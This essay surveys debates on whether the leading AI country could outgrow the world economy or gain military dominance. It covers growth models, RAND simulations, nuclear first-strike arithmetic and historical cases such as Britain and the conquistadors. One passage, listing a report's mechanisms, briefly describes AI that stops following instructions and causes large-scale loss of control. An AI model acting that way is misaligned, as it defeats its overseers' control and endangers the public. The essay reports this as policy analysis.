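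The companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of ability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He published OpenAI's loss figures to help with this, although he says they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, and wants to work on shared measures for pacing AI development.

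If the American companies slowed down alone, they would risk losing their lead. At its recent pace, Moonshot could match Anthropic's best released model a few months into an American pause, though it might take longer without new American models to learn from. A longer pause would need China's agreement or much tighter controls on its chip supply.

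## Could the leader in AI outgrow every other economy?

Whether a lead of a few months could change the balance between economies depends on how economies grow once AI can do most of the work.

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, meaning by the same constant percentage each year, the larger one keeps its proportional lead. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and if both grew by 2 per cent a year, it would still produce about eight times as much a century from now.

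Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising. If the rate depends on an economy's size, a large economy grows faster than a small one. A simple version is

dY/dt = 0.01Y²

where Y is output and t is time in years. The percentage growth rate is then Y itself, so an economy of size 2 grows by 2 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 by 1 per cent. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches

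Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.01Y₀t)

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The equation implies that the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50. This is physically impossible, so the equation can only describe a period before growth runs into limits.

Now suppose the follower can copy everything the leader does, two years late. In year 49 it has the output that the leader had in year 47, which is 33. The leader is then three times as large as the follower instead of 51 times. In general, if the follower is L years behind, the leader is larger by a factor of

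1 + L / (50 − t)

A two-year lag therefore leaves the leader only 8 per cent larger than the follower in year 25, but 21 times as large about five weeks before year 50. To keep up, the follower has to copy faster and faster as growth speeds up.

### Davidson's argument

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to AI. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. Once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would raise output and pay for still more. Davidson expects this to make growth superexponential, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. For one country to end up with nearly all the world's output, he thinks its output would eventually have to double every couple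 of years. He finds it plausible that output could one day double in weeks.

The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without aggression. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. Suppose the leader of size 2 faced three followers of size 1 that traded with one another. The followers would together have an economy of size 3, and after 33 years they would produce 300 to the leader's 6. To pull ahead, the leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

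The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise that share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. That figure roughly matches an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds, which would make the American share 73 per cent. China might also pass half if it led in AI. The United States and its allies already produce more than half between them.

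But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. Shares of world output would then stay the same, and the leader could still outgrow the rest. If output was doubling every year, the leader would soon make up its losses. The leader might also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

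But a leader whose growth depended on AI chips would probably lose more from a break with ASML and TSMC than countries that mainly farm or mine would.

Davidson gives more weight to the objection that technology spreads. Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Selling a product also reveals a lot about it, since customers can take a robot apart and rivals can distil any AI that a company sells access to. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing how performance rose with thinking time, made similar models much easier to build.

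AI companies would also have good reasons to work abroad. They could supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. American companies might take much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots. If Washington banned American companies from selling AI services abroad, they would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

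Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to accept lower income for a while and prevent its own companies from making profitable sales. He doubts that Americans would want to impoverish friendly democracies. He thinks the effort is most likely to come from the United States and its allies, which could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

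Members of such an alliance would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

### Space and single companies

Davidson also considers whether a country could get ahead by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than anyone who stayed on Earth.

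If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, their shares would not change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country had 90 per cent of world output because its technology was better, and it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. It would stay ahead even after its rivals caught up in technology, as they eventually would once there was little left to invent. A country with only 60 per cent of output would need some further advantage from moving first to take nearly everything, and Davidson does not try to determine whether it would have one. Its rivals would also have strong reasons to stop it before it got that far.

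A single company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it first gained a monopoly on the best AI and then built more physical capital than everyone else combined before its rivals caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before anyone built the machines. He still considers this outcome unlikely, partly because the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene.

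### How fast can rivals copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks Davidson overestimates the effect of copying. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they would still depend on people and institutions working at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

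He has made the same reply to Davidson. German engineers who took apart an American robot might need months or years to learn how to make one, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less once AI did the research, because few people would know the secrets.

Davidson answered that copying is easier than inventing, since the copier starts with clues. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it should make copying about 100 times as fast too. Kokotajlo largely agreed for when both sides have equally good AI, but he was imagining a leader with far better AI than anyone else's. Rivals' engineers could use recent open-weight models, though these might not help much if the frontier was moving fast enough.

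In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo also says that his original argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. If 90 per cent of their acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

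The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If a project makes only a small part of the world's progress, its lead, measured in time, will therefore shrink automatically as progress speeds up. Even so, Kokotajlo thought a single company might get far enough ahead if it did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of several years of rapid growth.

### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two blocs. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. A leader with this advantage could not necessarily force the follower to do anything.

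The model follows the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). A gap of zero means the two are level. After an initial head start has faded, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = bz + ρx

dh/dt = ch + μy

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if rivals tend to catch up. For example, a = −0.14 means that half the gap in quality disappears in about five years. The other numbers describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), better AI gets used more (ρ), and a bloc with a higher income buys more hardware (μ). The income gap is y. If the leader lacks hardware, it can't use its AI as widely, so it learns less.

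A lead can grow by itself in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** In the model, this happens if a is positive.
- **Development flywheel.** Even if rivals copy quickly, the lead grows if βρ is greater than ab. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows. If they are both 0.1, it is 0.01 and the lead disappears.
- **Hardware moat.** The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use and improve its AI more, which raises its income further.

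To illustrate, Sytsma gives the leader the same six-month head start in several scenarios and follows them for 20 years.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Rivals catch up quickly and hardware is very scarce | The blocs return to parity |
| Stable gap | Rivals catch up at a moderate pace | The leader keeps a limited lead |
| Development flywheel | Rivals catch up quickly, but use and quality strongly reinforce each other | The lead becomes enormous |
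| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up its own improvement | The lead becomes enormous |

He then ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen numbers and head starts of 3 to 24 months. About a fifth settled back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. When investment responded quickly, a longer head start raised the share of such outcomes from 46 to 62 per cent.

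The figure of one half depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 simulations, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The model therefore helps estimate what an intelligence explosion would do to the economy, but not how likely one is.

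The hundredfold gap also took a median of about 10 years to develop with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article of the same name.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of a policy to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 per cent with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 19 per cent and less than 1 per cent of cases respectively. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting forcefully later. It's unclear how a much poorer bloc could restrict a richer one's hardware unless it controlled something the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands controls ASML's machines.

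Sytsma assumes that AI can do everything human workers do, and he leaves out alliances and most trade. He also assumes that followers catch up at a constant rate. He notes that the lead would stop growing at some very large size if followers caught up faster the further behind they fell. The model can't settle the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo, because the speed of copying is one of its assumptions.

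### Work that AI can't speed up

Many economists doubt that growth would explode. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". When machines make some goods cheap, as they already have in farming, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and work that improves more slowly makes up more of the economy.

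Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of its workers' time. If AI does one of them instantly and for free, all the workers can move to the other, and output doubles. Making the AI even better at its share of the work adds nothing more. Economists call the remaining human work a weak link.

Computers have followed this pattern so far. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

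Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for the same pattern in American productivity data. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of task. But most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If private businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, while their existing kinds of machine kept improving, they would have lost 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023. The estimate is rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year.

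They then projected growth forwards. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040, is too slow. It forecasts at least 30 per cent by then, because it assumes AI will automate work sooner than Jones does.

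Forecasts for the next decade also differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whom Jones and Tonetti also cite, estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's figure is low partly because he assumes AI will struggle with tasks that have no clear measure of success. Such tasks are still harder for AI, but both estimates predate agents that can complete two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

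Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks these disagreements are largely about how seriously to take weak links. AI research may have its own weak links. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. It also slows if AI becomes more capable but no cheaper to run, because the number of automated researchers stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of computing power or data could also slow progress.

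*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that the last weak link may be people checking AI's work. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent left to human overseers would limit growth. But weak links need not last, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth explodes despite them if automation spreads fast enough.

Weak links are a better argument against endless acceleration than against one country becoming dominant. In the fixed-proportions example, a country that automated two thirds of its work would triple its output. If the United States did this and no other country's output grew, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. If it automated 90 per cent, its output would rise tenfold and its share to 77 per cent. It would keep that share only until other countries automated the same work.

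### Inventing and adopting

A country also has to put AI to use before it can gain much from it. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this will take decades, because developers have to turn better models into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners redesigned their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to make adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

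AI may spread faster than electricity did, because people can use it on the computers they already own, and AI agents can help reorganise work. But Davidson's argument depends on robots, which would still need new factories, legal approval and customers' trust.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and mass production across its industries, partly because it trained so many mechanical engineers. American productivity pulled ahead. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses made wider use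 of computers, and Japan fell behind.

If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model won't necessarily gain the most from it. Sytsma thinks China could have an advantage even without the best models, because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. But Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. AI that could install itself and train its users would depend less on a large supply of engineers.

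### Britain's industrial lead

Britain is the closest historical case of a country that might have outgrown the world. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it produced about 1 per cent of world output in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870. The eightfold rise that Davidson mentions therefore matches these figures only if we count from about 1500, more than two centuries before the industrial revolution. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's share rose about threefold. A similar rise would take the United States only to about half of world output, the minimum that Davidson thinks it needs.

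Britain tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America, where he built spinning machines from memory. Other emigrants took British methods to Belgium and France. Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 per cent around 1880 and fell to 14 per cent by 1913, when the United States had 32 per cent.

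Ding's theory explains part of this. Britain first got ahead by spreading iron machinery through many industries, which it could do because it had many skilled mechanics. The United States later overtook it in much the same way, with a larger population and more land.

Britain's experience suggests that a whole economy can't keep its methods secret for long, but Britain also grew slowly enough to give its rivals plenty of time. Slater's machines started work about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design in England. Britain's economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, and at that rate a 20-year lead makes an economy only about 1.5 times as large as its follower. At 30 per cent a year, the same lead would make it 190 times as large. To keep the gap to 1.5 times, the follower would have to copy the leader's methods within about 18 months. The best open-weight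 models already follow the frontier more closely than that, but copying a new factory takes much longer than copying a model file.

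## Would the leader in AI gain military dominance?

A country might dominate its rivals without first outgrowing them economically if its AI could invent weapons they couldn't counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that this will happen in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks. But the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, which he treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

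Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A six-month lead would be worth as much only if progress were 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if there is an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested that a temporary lead could become durable.

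Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks they would not have saved it from an opponent with superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could win any conflict that stayed below the nuclear level, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation either. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would give the leader enormous power over all the others. But complete world domination, which Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires, would take a strategic monopoly.

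### How certain would a first strike have to be?

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop the ones that survived. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must value victory before a first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of mounting it. Suppose I is negligible and retaliation would kill 9 million of the attacker's people. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have to value victory as highly as the lives of a million of them. With a 99 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 91,000.

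The strike is unlikely to be highly reliable because it has to work against every weapon. If a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it is 82 per cent. Engineers need about 3,000 successful tests in a row to be reasonably sure that something fails less than once in a thousand attempts, and an attacker cannot rehearse a strike on a rival's actual arsenal.

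The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks that even a superintelligent AI could not reliably estimate a plan's odds of success if the plan had thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had tested together. This uncertainty would deter most governments, though perhaps not one willing to lose a few cities.

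### Disarming by cyberattack

A cyberattack could disarm a rival by breaking its weapons or the systems that carry its launch orders. The attacker would have to disable all of them at about the same time, without alerting the rival beforehand. Fearon points out that a break in communications would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before engineers repaired the damage.

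The main defence is an air gap, which means not connecting a system to any outside network. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way to cross one. Air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet worm got into Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. But people had to carry it in, probably on USB drives, and it only delayed Iran's programme.

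Some nuclear forces can also fire without new orders. Every British prime minister writes letters, kept in a safe on each submarine, that tell the commander what to do if an enemy has destroyed the government. An attacker who cut off all transmissions from Britain would therefore still have to find any submarine on patrol to rule out retaliation.

Ordinary armed forces are easier targets because they depend on networks for almost everything. Fearon accepts that a country with far better hacking AI than its enemy could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. If both sides had such AI, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

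### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves travel only short distances through seawater. Navies therefore mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet. Aschenbrenner expects better sensor networks and analysis to locate even the quietest ones. AI could help to pick out faint patterns in the recordings of thousands of sensors. But someone would have to put those sensors in the sea, and analysis cannot recover a sound that none of them picked up.

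The attacker would also have to track every submarine until a weapon reached it. Half an hour after it was last detected, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within nearly 80 square kilometres.

Missiles on trucks are easier to see from above, but their owners can hide them in tunnels and surround them with decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may take more calculation than any computer could manage. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and an attacker might get by with a good approximation. However, if that approximation missed one launcher in a hundred, an attack on 200 launchers would leave two.

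If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not reach them. Fearon credits this idea to his colleague Andrew Lim.

### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel as an example of what defence can do. The defenders intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. If the weapons had been nuclear, the remaining 1 per cent would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

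More interceptors would help. Suppose each one has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and a rival launches 1,000 warheads. On average, one interceptor per warhead would let 200 through, three would let eight through, and five would let 0.3 through. Five per warhead would take 5,000 interceptors, or 55,000 if each warhead came with ten convincing decoys. Robot factories could build that many if Aschenbrenner is right that they could produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

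The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the interceptors fail independently. A manoeuvre or decoy that defeats the first interceptor will probably defeat the next four. Fearon notes that some missiles can already change course unpredictably.

A rival can also avoid missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons by sea or land. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon adds that a country that can't keep out drugs might not be able to keep out small nuclear bombs. To be safe, the leader would need to defend its ports and roads as well as its skies.

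### Drones from robot factories

Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* lists small AI-guided drones among the ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in lorries and used them to hit long-range bombers on their airfields. Fearon cites the attack as evidence that a determined enemy can get weapons past a border, which counts against the possibility of a perfect defence. But the attack also supports Aschenbrenner, because the drones were cheap and some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons.

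Other nuclear forces would be much harder for small drones to destroy. A mouse-sized drone can't store enough energy to fly across a continent, so something has to carry it most of the way. The drone could kill a person or damage exposed equipment, but it couldn't carry enough explosive to break open a missile silo, and it couldn't reach a submarine at sea.

Building weapons in large numbers also takes time. A country that made 4 million drones a year would have to double its production eight times to make a billion a year. That would take eight years if production doubled annually, or eight months if it doubled monthly, the pace Davidson considered for self-replicating machines. A lead of a few months in AI software would therefore be long enough only if robots could already build factories extremely fast.

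The leader's opponents would adapt. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. He expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so an army that used AI well would still depend on how fast it could replace its losses. Fearon thinks better targeting would generally favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed.

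### Could the rival respond in time?

A leader could combine a first strike with missile defences. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 200 weapons, ten would remain, and defences that stopped 90 per cent of those would let one through on average. Neither the strike nor the defences would have to be nearly perfect, so Fearon's objections are somewhat less convincing when the methods are combined than when he considers them separately.

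The time it takes to build weapons is another problem for the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, those 11 years would contain more than a century of ordinary progress.

Some countermeasures are much quicker. A government can disperse its launchers, keep bombers in the air or build decoys within months, but only if it knows it is in danger. A leader could avoid warning its rivals by keeping its breakthrough secret, but secrecy would make it harder to test whether the breakthrough worked.

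Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could invent weapons nobody has imagined, perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon replies that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

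We can't rule such weapons out, as Rendall and colleagues say, but we also can't estimate when one would arrive. They are therefore a poor basis for Aschenbrenner's confidence that a lead of a year or two would be enough. Using methods people can describe, a leader could probably threaten some nuclear forces that are safe today. But it probably couldn't gain a reliable strategic monopoly over a large, alert nuclear power unless its factories and weapons improved as fast as its software.

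### Turning military strength into power

North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny. It would be nearly helpless against either country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. These have kept its government safe from invasion, and the United States has not managed to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI leader could therefore be far stronger than China or Russia and still fail to get its way on anything they considered vital.

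Winning a war does not guarantee control even where nobody can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States quickly defeated the Iraqi army and the Taliban, but it couldn't establish the kind of government it wanted in Iraq or Afghanistan. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem. If people suspected that every message in the occupier's favour came from its AI, they might resist more.

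Intelligence also has limits in war itself, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France in six weeks, but it was a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. Weisiger argues that AGI could pick the best available gamble but not make it safe. But a leader that could survive several failed gambles would depend less on each one succeeding, and robots would reduce the casualties when one failed.

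CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington research organisation, argues that a country would have to apply AGI to useful tasks at a reasonable cost before it gained any power from it. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, names five mechanisms by which AGI could raise or lower a state's power:

1. Faster growth and greater productive capacity. A richer country can buy more weapons and offer more to its allies.
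2. Influence over the world's information. If people in many countries got their news and advice from one country's AI, its government could try to shape what they believed.
3. New military capabilities, such as the ones Aschenbrenner describes.
4. Misalignment or loss of control on a large scale. A country whose AI stopped following instructions could suffer a disaster of its own making, and the damage might spread to its rivals.
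5. Political effects further down the line. Mass unemployment could divide a country, for example, or its neighbours could unite against it.

The last two could hurt the leader most, because it would use the most advanced AI first and most widely. A lead in AI could therefore weaken a country that handled it badly.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe even while only the United States had atomic bombs. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

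The American monopoly on atomic bombs was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one. The Soviet Union also had a huge army in Europe, which could have advanced west while American bombers tried to reach Soviet cities.

Some people wanted the United States to exploit its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. American leaders chose not to do this, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

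This is good evidence that exclusive possession of a powerful weapon does not automatically bring domination. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can answer that superintelligence would improve every weapon at once, and could manufacture them much faster than the United States built bombs. A future leader might also be more ruthless than President Truman. But to dominate this way, the leader would need factories as well as ideas, and enough time to use them before a rival catches up.

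OpenAI suggested in 2026 that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI. Creating a more stable order after 1945 took decades of work, and there were several close calls.

### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, one of the largest cities in the world.

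Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards but were not enough by themselves. The Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of them. When Cortés returned, he had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac.

Francisco Pizarro was also lucky in Peru. With only 168 men, he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, just after a civil war that had followed a deadly epidemic. Peoples the Incas had conquered then fought on his side.

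The same advantages failed in southern Chile. The Mapuche had no capital or emperor for the Spanish to capture. They learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and kept most of their land for another three centuries.

These cases support Aschenbrenner on one important point, because small groups with a modest technical lead did conquer empires of millions. But they succeeded against enemies who were divided, sick and unfamiliar with their methods. An AI leader might also face divided enemies, and could win allies by sharing its technology. But it would be less likely to surprise China, Russia or the United States, which already use AI and spy on one another.

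### Fear of losing could start a war

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens, even if the advantage would never have materialised. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), around this danger. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any country from making a bid for superintelligence. If one tried anyway, its rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks on the project and bomb data centres if necessary.

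*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the race to AGI less stable than the Cold War. A nuclear power could wait because it could still retaliate if its enemy struck first. In this model, the country that loses the race can't retaliate at all, so it gains no safety by waiting. But the model assumes that AGI brings absolute domination. If the loser kept a working nuclear arsenal, much of the reason to rush would disappear.

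Leaders' beliefs about the advantage of being first may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played American officials responding to AGI. Those who thought being first would bring a large advantage favoured more aggressive action. A RAND model of the race suggests that governments will continue to have an incentive to speed up development.

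*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants the United States to consider and prepare for military strikes on Chinese data centres. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would go that far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computers that seem to be doing no harm. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a rival just as much, and Taiwan, with its chip factories, could be where a crisis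 turned into war.

The leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that such promises would be hard to believe. A penalty large enough to restrain a government today might look trivial once that government had overwhelming power, and a later government might have different goals. The paper still argues that reassurance could help, because rivals won't be certain that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leader would abuse it. A promise therefore only has to reduce their fear enough to make war look like the worse choice.

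In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing to survive a rival's lead instead of trying to prevent it. During the Cold War, each superpower built nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike, so it had less reason to fire early in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces and to make its own AI industry harder to cripple, which it could do, for example, by spreading out its data centres and keeping spare equipment.

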